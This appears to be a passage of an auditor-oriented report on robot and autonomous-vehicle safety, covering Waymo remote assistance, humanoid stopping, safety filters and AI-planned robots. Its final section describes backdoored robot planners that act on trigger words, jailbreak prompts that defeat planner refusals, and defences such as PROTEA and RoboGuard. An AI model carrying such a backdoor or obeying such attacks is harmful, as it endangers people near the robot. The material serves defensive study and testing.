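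Waymo's freeway service stopped twice in the same year. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones, and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix. Rides resumed in late July. On 5 November, three cars drove into another closure, and a day later one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard. Waymo replied that the November construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Both stoppages were deliberate, unlike the December stalls, but the November incidents show that a recall and two months off the freeway had not solved the problem.

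Waymo issued two more recalls on 20 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 4,488 cars and reports that they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The recall over hand-controlled intersections is relevant to the change Waymo made after the power cut, because police had to direct traffic at some of the dark intersections. A car that treats a dark light as a four-way stop may move when its turn comes, even if an officer is signaling it to wait. The auditor should test a dark signal together with a person giving hand signals that contradict the normal order of turns.

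### When advice amounts to driving

In remote driving, a person at a distance controls the steering, speed and brakes, which requires a fast and continuous connection. In remote assistance, the car drives itself, and the person answers a question or offers guidance. This should still work over a slow connection. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by his office on seven companies.

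Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its service does not rely on remote drivers. Its staff don't continuously watch the cars, and the cars can reject their suggestions. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman disputes that the line between remote assistant and driver is so clear. He argues that a person can count as a driver without having an accelerator, if the car depends on that person's input. He suggests that a Waymo car asking for help may briefly drop from Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, where it needs no human driver within its operating limits, to Level 2, where a person has to supervise.

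The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a case that supports part of his argument. A remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car could have rejected the advice but did not. An auditor should therefore classify each type of request by what a wrong answer could make the car do. A wrong answer about whether a road is closed may cause a passenger a detour, but one about whether a bus is letting children off may put a child in front of a moving car.

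All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The companies can test this on a closed track by having an assistant deliberately give wrong answers and counting how many the car acts on.

### Who the assistants are

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car. Whether that is ample or barely enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, while the company had reported only 21 disengagements in 2020. These two figures may count different things, so auditors should agree on a definition before they ask for such data.

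About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, some in the Philippines, and hold a local driving licence rather than a US one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it checks every assistant's driving history and criminal record, and tests for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. None of these checks shows that an assistant knows what an extended stop sign on an American school bus means. A US licence is some evidence of that, but a test on the exact questions the cars send would be better evidence.

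The senator's report also criticises the delay on the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 for those abroad, and the averages at other companies ranged from about 100 to 300. Research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres in an extra 100 milliseconds, which matters to someone steering. The extra delay matters far less to a car already stopped at a dark traffic light than a queue of several minutes for an assistant. The car should still check the scene again before acting on an answer, since a pedestrian may have stepped out after the assistant's picture was taken.

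Few rules cover remote assistance. In February 2026, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to work in the United States, according to Senator Markey's office. Markey called for federal oversight (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026) and planned a bill with standards for location, delay, qualifications and reporting. Until such standards exist, an auditor has to use the company's own limits and ask what evidence supports them.

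### Testing the car, the staff and the records

The collision test needs a closed track and a soft dummy. The auditor should vary where the dummy ends up, including under the car with only a leg showing, and repeat some runs with a deliberate error in the map. In every run, the car should stay still after contact until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The remote assistants should take part without knowing where the dummy is. In the San Francisco crash, the pedestrian's legs were visible in one wide-angle camera view throughout, but an assistant who gets a three-second clip of the impact may not look there.

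The auditor should then cut the connection just after the impact. Several companies told Markey that their cars typically pull over when they cannot reach an assistant in time. Pulling over is sensible when a car with a passenger has a poor signal, but after a collision the car could repeat the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. The right response depends on what the car was doing when the connection failed, as it does for a robot dog that loses contact with its operator.

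The auditor needs to know where waiting cars stop as well as how long they wait. A car that stops before an intersection holds up one lane, while one that stops inside it can block traffic from four directions, including an ambulance. The company can replay the December outage in simulation with its current fleet and staffing, then run a drill in which real assistants face a sudden tenfold rise in requests. The results should include the longest wait, because an average can hide a car that blocked a fire station for half an hour. They should also include the assistants' accuracy, since people rushing through a queue may start to approve everything.

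Staff also need practice in recognising an injury and calling the emergency services themselves. Koopman recommends that they call whenever they have any reason to suspect an injury. With the dispatchers' agreement, the auditor can stage a crash during a shift and time how long staff take to call.

The records from these exercises should be detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened, which Cruise's were not. Its incident database recorded who had opened it but not who had viewed the photographs, and a forensic review could not establish which video the company had shown the DMV. A useful log would preserve the images each assistant received, the time and content of every answer, and what the car did next. As with the robot dog's command log, someone who did not see the collision test should try to reconstruct it from this record, up to the car's final stop. Comparing that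 account with the company's own report of the test will show whether the company left out any of the car's movements.

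## Stopping and collision avoidance in humanoids

Humanoids, like robot dogs, need power to stay upright. Cutting the power, which makes a factory arm safe, can cause a humanoid to fall on someone standing beside it.

A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses energy, but a humanoid's safe state is usually a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its sensors, software and motors keep working. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

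Researchers at Siemens built a small work cell to find out how much of a humanoid's stop function existing standards can cover. In the cell, a Unitree G1 EDU carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the 3 by 1.5 metre space, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety PLC sends a stop signal over wireless PROFIsafe. A program on the robot receives the signal and commands the walking software to make the robot halt and stand.

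Engineers can calculate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH) for the detection and decision parts of this chain. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the PFH is 9.06E-10 for detection, 5.00E-09 for the safety PLC and its modules, and 1.45E-09 for the two contactors, the switches that cut the power. The total of about 7.4E-09 satisfies PL e. In the humanoid cell, the wireless link and the robot's own software replace the contactors, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously. Without that number, engineers cannot calculate a PFH for the complete stop function or assign it a performance level.

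The G1's onboard computer isn't safety-rated either, and an intruder may be able to control it through Unitree's security flaws. Ding and colleagues therefore claim only that the external parts can be evaluated to PL e. They tentatively compare the robot's stop to category 1, although a category 1 stop ends with the power off and this robot keeps its motors on to stay upright, which is closer to category 2. They leave the classification open until someone verifies when, if ever, the robot cuts power to its motors.

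Stopping a humanoid more abruptly can also make it less safe. The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but when one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step and put that foot where it can catch the robot's weight. An abrupt halt mid-step could disturb the robot more than its balance software can correct. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the stop signal arrives, and the auditor has to plan for the slowest case.

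### Standing, crouching, support and distance

A designer can choose among several responses, or combine them.

| Response | Main advantage | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still under power | The robot stops quickly and keeps hold of its load | It falls if the balance software, a sensor or a motor fails |
| Crouch, then cut power | The robot has less height to fall | It needs power and balance on the way down, and may trap a hand |
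| Stop on a harness or frame | Power can go off at once | The support limits where the robot can work, and can itself fail |
| Keep people out of reach | Protection doesn't depend on balance | The zone takes up space, and someone may enter it |

Ding and colleagues chose to keep the robot, a G1, standing. They interrupted its communications in four ways, three times each, and it reached a stable standstill every time. That is encouraging, but after only 12 trials the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The trials also covered only wireless faults. If the balance software itself crashes, the robot can't keep itself upright.

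A crouch reduces the energy of a later fall. If a 41 kg humanoid crouches until its centre of mass can drop only 0.2 metres instead of 0.6, the fall releases about 80 joules instead of 240. But a crouch that takes two seconds is too slow as a first response, since a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time. It works better as a second stage, if nobody has reset the robot after it stopped walking.

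A robot on a harness can still swing after its power goes off. A keep-out zone is the only option in the table that protects people when the robot falls over unsupported. The zone has to cover the area the robot could fall into as well as the area where it walks. A robot 1.3 metres tall can hit someone about 1.3 metres from its feet, and farther away if its arms are stretched out or holding something.

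### How far away the light curtain has to be

In measurements from the Siemens cell, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds to respond, the input module up to 10, the safety PLC up to 40, the wireless link up to 39 in normal operation, and the program on the robot up to 20. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The slowest values add up to about 1.12 seconds, and the robot's stop accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that.

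At the ISO 13855 walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person approaching the robot covers 1.6 × 1.12 = 1.79 metres in that time, which is already more than the shorter side of the cell. If the robot is itself walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, it could close up to another 0.56 metres. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide adds 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres, bringing the total to almost 2.5 metres. Slowing the robot near the open side, or placing its work stations farther from it, would reduce the problem.

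The 1.12-second figure also depends on a working wireless link. If the link fails just as someone steps through the curtain, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the lost connection as a stop signal. The slowest of the 12 communication tests took 1.3 seconds, which would add nearly 30 centimetres to the distance. An auditor should use the longer time. The space for a fall must be added separately, because the formula assumes that the danger ends once the machine has stopped.

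### The standard still being written

No published ISO standard covers this kind of robot in a factory. BSI, the British standards body, explained the gap when the new standard was proposed. ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, on service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

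ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. According to ISO, it will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots "with actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. Serbia's standards institute (ISS) recorded a working draft in June 2025 in *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026 the responsible committee was reviewing a committee draft. National standards bodies normally then have to vote on a more advanced draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around the middle of 2028.

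Until ISO 25785-1 is published, a claim that a humanoid complies with it can only refer to a draft that may change. An auditor can use the draft as a list of topics, and should record which version the maker used. The standard covers industrial environments, so compliance won't show that a humanoid is safe in a kitchen. A project to adopt the text in Europe began in January 2026. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the German record of that project, lists further exclusions, such as freezers, explosive atmospheres and loads like molten metal.

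According to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, companies that deploy humanoids bear the risk of injury and damage from falls until such standards exist. A buyer can reduce that risk by making the purchase conditional on measured stopping times and fall tests. Publishing the standards won't be enough to close the gap that Ding and colleagues describe, because someone will still have to show how reliably a particular robot's software keeps it upright.

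### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Where standards are missing, safety depends more on the maker's own safety staff. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that develops humanoids for factories and homes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

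Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests in July 2025 in which the robot, a Figure 02, moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The first claim describes a measurement and the second an estimate, but both are multiples, so checking them requires the force in newtons, the part of the body he had in mind and the shape of the surface that struck the gauge. Together, they imply that a skull fractures at less than ten times the pain threshold he used, which a specialist could compare with published data.

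The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in the steel door. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for tracking such near misses.

He says he then pressed for an emergency stop to protect employees working near the robots. According to Gizmodo's account of the complaint, the company at first cooperated, then more or less abandoned the work. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists keeping a certified emergency stop among his recommendations, and says his last written warnings concerned both the robot's force and the end of safety certification efforts. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* quotes a further allegation that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he "did not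 like the aesthetic appearance" of it.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". According to the complaint, the company gave him a different reason on 2 September 2025, a "change in direction". None of the claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

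A verdict might not settle the engineering questions. One of the California laws that Gruendel relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. Under another, courts presume retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer can rebut that presumption. A jury could therefore find for Gruendel without deciding how hard the robot hits. It could also find for Figure because the company had another reason to dismiss him, even if the robot was dangerous.

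An auditor can examine those questions directly, given the right records.

| Allegation | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Excessive impact force | Original force and pressure readings, gauge calibration, robot and software versions, commanded speed, photographs of the set-up |
| Blow to the refrigerator | Robot log, near-miss report, repair record, analysis of the cause, changes made afterwards |
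| Abandoned emergency stop work | Specification, test results, letters to and from the certifier, the decision to end the work and who approved it |
| Removed safety feature | Change request, risk assessments before and after, signatures |
| Weakened safety plan | Every dated version, including the one investors saw |

The last row refers to Gruendel's claim that the company downgraded a safety plan after investors saw it. The lack of a near-miss report for the refrigerator would be a finding about Figure's record-keeping, but it wouldn't prove that the blow happened as he describes. The auditor should also speak to employees without their managers present, because Gruendel says some brought their concerns directly to him instead of using the anonymous survey he set up.

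Figure has since introduced a newer robot, the Figure 03. Even undisputed results from the Figure 02 wouldn't show how hard the new robot hits, so the auditor should repeat the impact test on it.

### How a safety filter changes a planned motion

An emergency stop works after somebody has noticed the danger. A safety filter is meant to keep the robot's arm or body from getting that close. It sits between the software that plans the task and the motors. At each control step it receives the planned motion, which engineers write as u_ref, and looks for the nearest motion that respects the safety limits:

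choose u to make ‖u − u_ref‖² as small as possible,
provided that the safety index φ changes at an acceptable rate and the motors can carry out u

The safety index φ is zero or negative when the robot is safe and positive when it has broken a limit. For collisions, the simplest version is the required gap minus the actual gap. If the planned motion meets the conditions, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that meets them.

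Filters differ mainly in what they accept as a safe rate of change. A widely used type, the control barrier function, sets this condition:

rate of change of φ ≤ −λ × φ

For an arm moving straight towards a shelf, this means:

approach speed ≤ λ × (actual gap − required gap)

The closer the arm gets, the more slowly it must approach. With λ set to 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m outside the required gap, but only 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m. If the arm always kept to this limit, it would never enter the required gap.

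The arm can obey only if it can brake hard enough. Suppose it moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. If the filter starts to act only 0.10 metres from the shelf, full braking leaves an impact speed of:

√(1² − 2 × 2 × 0.10) = √0.6, or about 0.77 m/s

The arm still has 60% of its kinetic energy when it hits. The choice of λ determines whether this happens. The following figures assume that the required gap is zero and that the arm brakes fully whenever it can't meet the condition.

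| λ per second | Gap at which the filter acts | Braking required at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1 m/s² | No collision |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 2 m/s² | No collision, but no braking in reserve |
| 5 | 0.20 m | 5 m/s² | Collision at 0.45 m/s |
| 10 | 0.10 m | 10 m/s² | Collision at 0.77 m/s |

A low λ also has a drawback, because it slows the arm near objects. At λ = 1, the arm can approach a shelf at no more than 0.2 m/s once it is within 20 centimetres. An owner who finds the robot too slow may be tempted to raise the setting. The robot would then do its daily work faster, but it would also move faster towards anything in its way.

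### An index that improves until the collision

Many filters add the approach speed to the index so that they act earlier when the robot is moving fast. The index can then improve while the gap is still closing. Take this one, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second:

φ = 0.05 − gap + 0.6 × approach speed

Suppose the same arm is moving at 1 m/s when its sensors first detect an obstacle 0.30 metres away. The index is 0.35, well into the unsafe range, but full braking would still stop the arm 5 centimetres short of the obstacle.

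If the filter requires the index to fall by only 0.1 per second, it brakes less than fully, because it stays as close as it can to the planned motion. It brakes at about 1.8 m/s² at first and more gently as the arm slows. The index falls as required the whole time, but the arm still hits the obstacle at about 0.43 m/s.

Requiring a much faster fall doesn't necessarily help. A fall of 1.5 per second would need about 4.2 m/s² of braking, which is more than this arm can produce, so no possible motion meets the condition. The arm still stops in time if the software is programmed to brake as hard as it can in that case, but it hits the obstacle at its full 1 m/s if the software is programmed to pass on the planned motion unchanged.

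### Seven filters and a real G1

In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) at Arizona State University and Carnegie Mellon University tested seven humanoid safety filters and found both kinds of failure. Of the three basic filters, one requires a fixed rate of improvement once the robot reaches a limit, one requires faster improvement the worse the violation is, and the third, the control barrier function, also restricts the robot before it reaches the limit. Three more are versions of these that can relax a limit, at a penalty, when no motion satisfies every limit. The seventh finds the smallest relaxation that makes some motion possible, then follows the planned motion as closely as the relaxed limits allow.

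These filters failed without anyone breaking into the robot. Bao and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that is delivering medication when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water as well. Each errand may be safe by itself, but the first can leave the robot's arm in a position, or moving in a way, that the filter can't handle when the second begins. They counted a case only if the original task succeeded alone, the added request also succeeded, and the robot then had a collision or got stuck (a deadlock) when it returned to the original task.

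The tests ran in SPARK, a simulation testbed for humanoid safety, and began with a single obstacle. Each of the seven filters failed in at least one single-obstacle case. In one case, the filter required too low a rate of improvement, and the arm was moving too fast to turn away in time. Raising the rate prevented the collision, but raising it further made the robot fail again. The part of the arm closest to the obstacle had changed from the wrist to the elbow, which couldn't move away as quickly as the filter now required. Only a narrow range of settings worked, and only for that task and obstacle.

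The paper is less clear about how far the robot stayed from the obstacle in the original tasks. It lists their smallest clearances as 0.0187 to 0.2729 centimetres, which would mean that the robot passed within 3 millimetres of the obstacle even when nothing went wrong. The figures seem more likely to be in metres, which would make the clearances about 2 to 27 centimetres. The unit matters because a task in which the robot misses the obstacle by a fraction of a millimetre should fail an audit even before anyone adds a second request.

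The researchers then reproduced one randomly chosen case for each filter on a real Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a fixed obstacle. All seven cases produced the same kind of failure as in the simulation, which is good evidence that the simulator didn't create the problem. The tests don't show how a walking robot would respond, including whether it would fall. The researchers also matched the obstacle's position to the simulation, so the tests don't include the errors a robot makes when it locates obstacles itself.

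### What "three times as many" measures

Bao and colleagues also compared their search tool with random sampling. In the abstract, they report that the tool discovered three times as many attacks, but in the introduction they report 1.86 times. The results support only the second figure. With 125 simulation trials per scenario, the tool found 3,277 requests that led to failure and random sampling found 1,760. Both methods found at least one failure in every scenario.

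The number of scenarios is also inconsistent. The text describes 35, five for each filter, but the results table has 40. The published success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% fit 40 scenarios, or 5,000 trials. The totals also include deadlocks, so they don't show how many collisions there were.

The random sampling result may worry a robot's owner more. About a third of the randomly placed intermediate goals in these scenarios led to failure, so an unlucky combination of errands could have the same effect without an attacker. The rate can't be applied to a real hospital, because people don't send robots to random points in space and the researchers chose scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common such failures are.

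A deliberate attack would also take preparation, since the study assumes that the attacker knows the filter, its settings, the layout of the room and the task to be disrupted, and that the robot accepts new requests in the middle of a job. It isn't clear how many robots in use have such filters. The abstract refers to filters "shipped with humanoid robots", but the paper's ethics statement says the tested filters are not yet part of manufacturers' default configurations. An auditor should therefore start by asking the maker which filter the robot runs, if any, and who can change its settings.

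### Testing the filter where the robot will work

The settings have to suit the site. The auditor should measure how hard each arm can brake with its heaviest load, and how long the robot takes to detect an obstacle. If detection takes 0.1 seconds, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 0.10 metres before the filter can respond, so an arm that needs 0.25 metres to stop needs at least 0.35 metres in total. The tests should bring different parts of the robot close to the obstacle, since a setting that protects the hand may not protect the elbow. The owner has to repeat the tests when somebody moves a shelf or gives the robot a heavier tray.

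Testing each task separately would have missed every failure that Bao and colleagues found. A robot with 20 tasks has 380 ordered pairs of different tasks and 6,840 sequences of three. The maker can run these in simulation and record the smallest gap in each and whether the robot finished. The auditor can then repeat the runs with the smallest gaps on the real robot, using soft obstacles. Some runs should interrupt a task halfway, as a new request from another user might. Tests should also cover open areas, because the study found no sign that the problematic intermediate goals were concentrated near obstacles.

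Bao and colleagues suggest forbidding new requests once a task is scheduled. This would make an attack much harder to time, but it would be less convenient for users. It wouldn't remove accidental failures, since each task still starts from wherever the last one left the robot. They also say that many scenarios don't allow a successful attack, so their claim that an adversary "can always" steer a robot into trouble as long as filters consider only the present moment is too strong. A site test can therefore still find layouts and schedules that withstand attacks, although it can't prove that no bad sequence exists.

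The auditor also needs to see what the robot does when no safe motion exists. One way to test this is to move soft obstacles towards an arm from two sides until the filter can't satisfy both clearance limits. The maker should be able to say beforehand which limit the software will relax. It is better to relax the limit for a cardboard box than the one for a person, but a filter that weights all limits equally treats them the same. The log should record that the filter couldn't satisfy every limit, so that the owner learns about it before someone is injured.

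A deadlock may prevent a collision but still leave a hazard, such as a robot frozen while holding hot soup over a patient's bed. Staff need a way to free the robot without reaching between its arms. Stopping the arms suddenly can also upset the robot's balance, so the tests should include stops made while it is mid-step.

Finally, the auditor should freeze the filter's software while the robot is walking and then trigger the light curtain. On a robot like the G1 in the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop signal runs on the same onboard computer as the balance software, so a fault that disables the filter could also disable both. The test needs an empty cell with mats on the floor. If the robot falls, the auditor should measure how far it landed from its last footstep and compare that with the distance to the edge of the keep-out zone.

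## Robots that take instructions through AI models

A safety filter can keep a robot's elbow away from a shelf, but it doesn't check what the robot is carrying or why. The software that plans the task determines both, and in some robots that software is an AI model. A language model used as a planner turns an instruction such as "make coffee" into a list of actions, like finding the cup and picking it up, and conventional software then carries them out. A vision-language-action model outputs low-level arm commands at every step instead of writing a list.

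Both kinds of model turn ordinary information into commands. An auditor of the UR20 can list the ports and buttons that start a motion, but a robot with an AI planner may act on any input its model receives. For example, the researchers at the Chaos Communication Congress gained root access to a Unitree robot by giving instructions to its AI agent.

| Input | Who might change it | What the auditor should find out |
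|---|---|---|
| Speech and typed text | Anyone within earshot or with access to the app | Whether a visitor can give the robot a task |
| Signs and labels in view | Anyone who can put up a notice | Whether a written notice can change the task |
| Memory and stored records | Earlier users, staff, anyone who can edit the database | Whether one person's entry can alter another person's task |
| Training data | The model's supplier and its subcontractors | Who supplied and approved each data set |

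Researchers have begun to test several of these inputs. The benchmark *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) measures how vision-language-action models follow visual cues. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes altered models that misbehave when a particular object comes into view.

The form of a model's output also affects how often it refuses harmful instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a simulation study in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as a user's text request. They refused 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18–19% when they commanded the arm's positions or joint angles directly. An auditor therefore can't rely on a chatbot's safety record, even if the robot runs the same model.

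The same request may produce different motions, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Moving an object a few centimetres can also change the plan. A robot that succeeds in one demonstration may therefore act differently in the next.

### A planner altered in training

Researchers at Binghamton University in New York have studied an attack on robot planners and a defence. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) showed that someone who controls part of a planner's training can make it plan a harmful task when an instruction contains a chosen trigger word, but work normally otherwise.

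Altered planners built on seven language models produced harmful steps in at least 97.3% of cases when the instruction contained a trigger word. Without one, they scored at least 99.4% for normal behaviour. Another test ran plans for six chores and pastimes, such as reading a book, in a simulated home. For each of the five models in this test, the altered planner's average success rate was slightly higher than the clean planner's, for example 56.8% against 53.2%, so a buyer comparing the two on task success would have chosen the altered one.

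The team left the general language model unchanged and altered only a small add-on that adapts it to a job such as kitchen work. The auditor therefore has to record the origin and version of every add-on, as well as the name of the model.

For the physical demonstration, the researchers put a UR5e, a smaller relative of the UR20, on a mobile base and gave it toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked it to serve an apple and included a trigger word, it made a cutting motion on the toy hand. This shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but one demonstration doesn't establish a success rate on hardware. Patel (2026) points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the team had deliberately compromised the model, so the test doesn't show that ordinary robots respond to trigger words.

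A real attacker would need to influence the model's training and get the word into an instruction. Getting the word in is easy if the robot takes spoken requests from strangers. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Patel that influencing the training is plausible because many robotics companies use models that someone else has trained.

One of the team's measurements may help auditors detect altered planners. Words that weren't triggers set off the harmful plan in 2.5% of cases in planners with 10 triggers and 1.6% in planners with 20. If other altered planners behave similarly, adding 300 different unusual words to harmless instructions would expose the alteration more than 99% of the time. A planner with fewer triggers might still pass. Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) announces a scanner that looks for hidden triggers in language models, but Al Nahian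 and colleagues left formal tests of defences to later work. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than a complete record of who trained the planner and on what data.

### How well PROTEA detects a harmful plan

The Binghamton defence, which Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROTEA*, uses a second language model to judge the plan:

1. The software removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from its description of the home.
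2. The judge reads the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far.
3. If the judge labels the action malicious, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, the software predicts how the action will change the objects, updates its record and goes on to the next action.

The record is meant to detect harm that builds up over several steps. In the paper's example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Serving the coffee looks harmless without a record that the cup held bleach.

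To test this, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 they wrote by hand. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the judge reads the whole plan once.

| Judge model | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Alarms that were correct: whole plan | Alarms that were correct: PROTEA |
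|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simpler check, apart from a negligible gain for one judge, and it raised more false alarms. Judging one action at a time led the models to flag harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin, switching on a second light or throwing away clean towels. Three other judges did much worse with the simpler check, catching 50.7% to 78.7% of harmful plans, and PROTEA substantially improved their detection. Whether PROTEA helps therefore depends on the judge model, so an owner who changes that model has to repeat the test.

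The share of correct alarms also depends on the proportion of harmful plans in the test. If half the test's plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's results with the simpler check would mean that it wrongly stopped about 7.3% of harmless plans. At that rate, in a home where only one plan in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 plans would produce nine or ten correct alarms and about 730 false ones, and the owner would probably switch the check off.

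The researchers ran each plan only once with each judge and method, so the results don't show how often a judge would change its verdict on a repeat run. All six judges are older models, and current ones may do better. The team also showed a physical robot arm carrying out a harmful plan by throwing away a container of medicine. This demonstrates the danger but doesn't measure how often such plans would be detected. PROTEA also relies on a correct description of the room. If the camera software identifies the bleach as water, the record will list the cup as holding water.

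### RoboGuard's results in two sets of tests

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against explicit rules. A separate language model, which never receives the user's request, uses a map of the robot's surroundings to turn general rules, such as not harming anyone, into specific ones, such as not driving to where a person is standing. Conventional software then rejects the plan if it breaks any of the specific rules.

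RoboGuard's developers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each worded ten ways, at three types of simulated site. When they used prompts designed to defeat the planner's own refusals, the planner carried out 92.3% of the unsafe tasks without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guardrail's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 harmful prompts succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, and RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks. Even if the trials were independent, these results would be consistent with RoboGuard missing about 8% of harmful prompts and blocking up to 26% of safe tasks.

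The paper proves mathematically that the final plan always obeys the specific rules. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model wrote the right rules, and the remaining failures came from that step. For example, some tests required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compared RoboGuard with their own system, SafeGate, and got much worse results from RoboGuard.

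| Check | Unsafe commands allowed, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 | Hazardous simulated tasks allowed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | 28 |
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 | Not tested |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. RoboGuard's developers mostly tested openly harmful requests, such as hitting a person. Many of the household tasks were dangerous because of missing information or later consequences. For example, "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no obvious rule, but nobody has said what is in the bottle. An audit report that cites the 2.3% should therefore describe the requests behind it.

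Obi and colleagues are independent of RoboGuard's developers, but they have an interest in SafeGate and compiled the benchmark. Their counts of safe and unsafe commands also exclude ambiguous ones, where the right response is to ask for clarification. SafeGate asked about only 28.3% of those, and an auditor would want to know how many of the others it allowed. GPT-4o asked about 91.3%, but it also held up nearly half of the safe commands. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that too many requests for help can overwhelm human operators, as happened to Waymo's remote assistants during the power cut.

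### Current models in control of a robot

Owners would need these checks less if the models refused dangerous tasks themselves. Chang, Yang and colleagues tested whether they do in *Look Before You Jump In*, a benchmark published in November 2026. It has 91 hazardous household scenes in which the only safe response is not to carry out the instruction, and 12 safe scenes for comparison. Twelve general-purpose models controlled a simulated arm through commands such as pick and place, and software checked the state of the simulation for harm.

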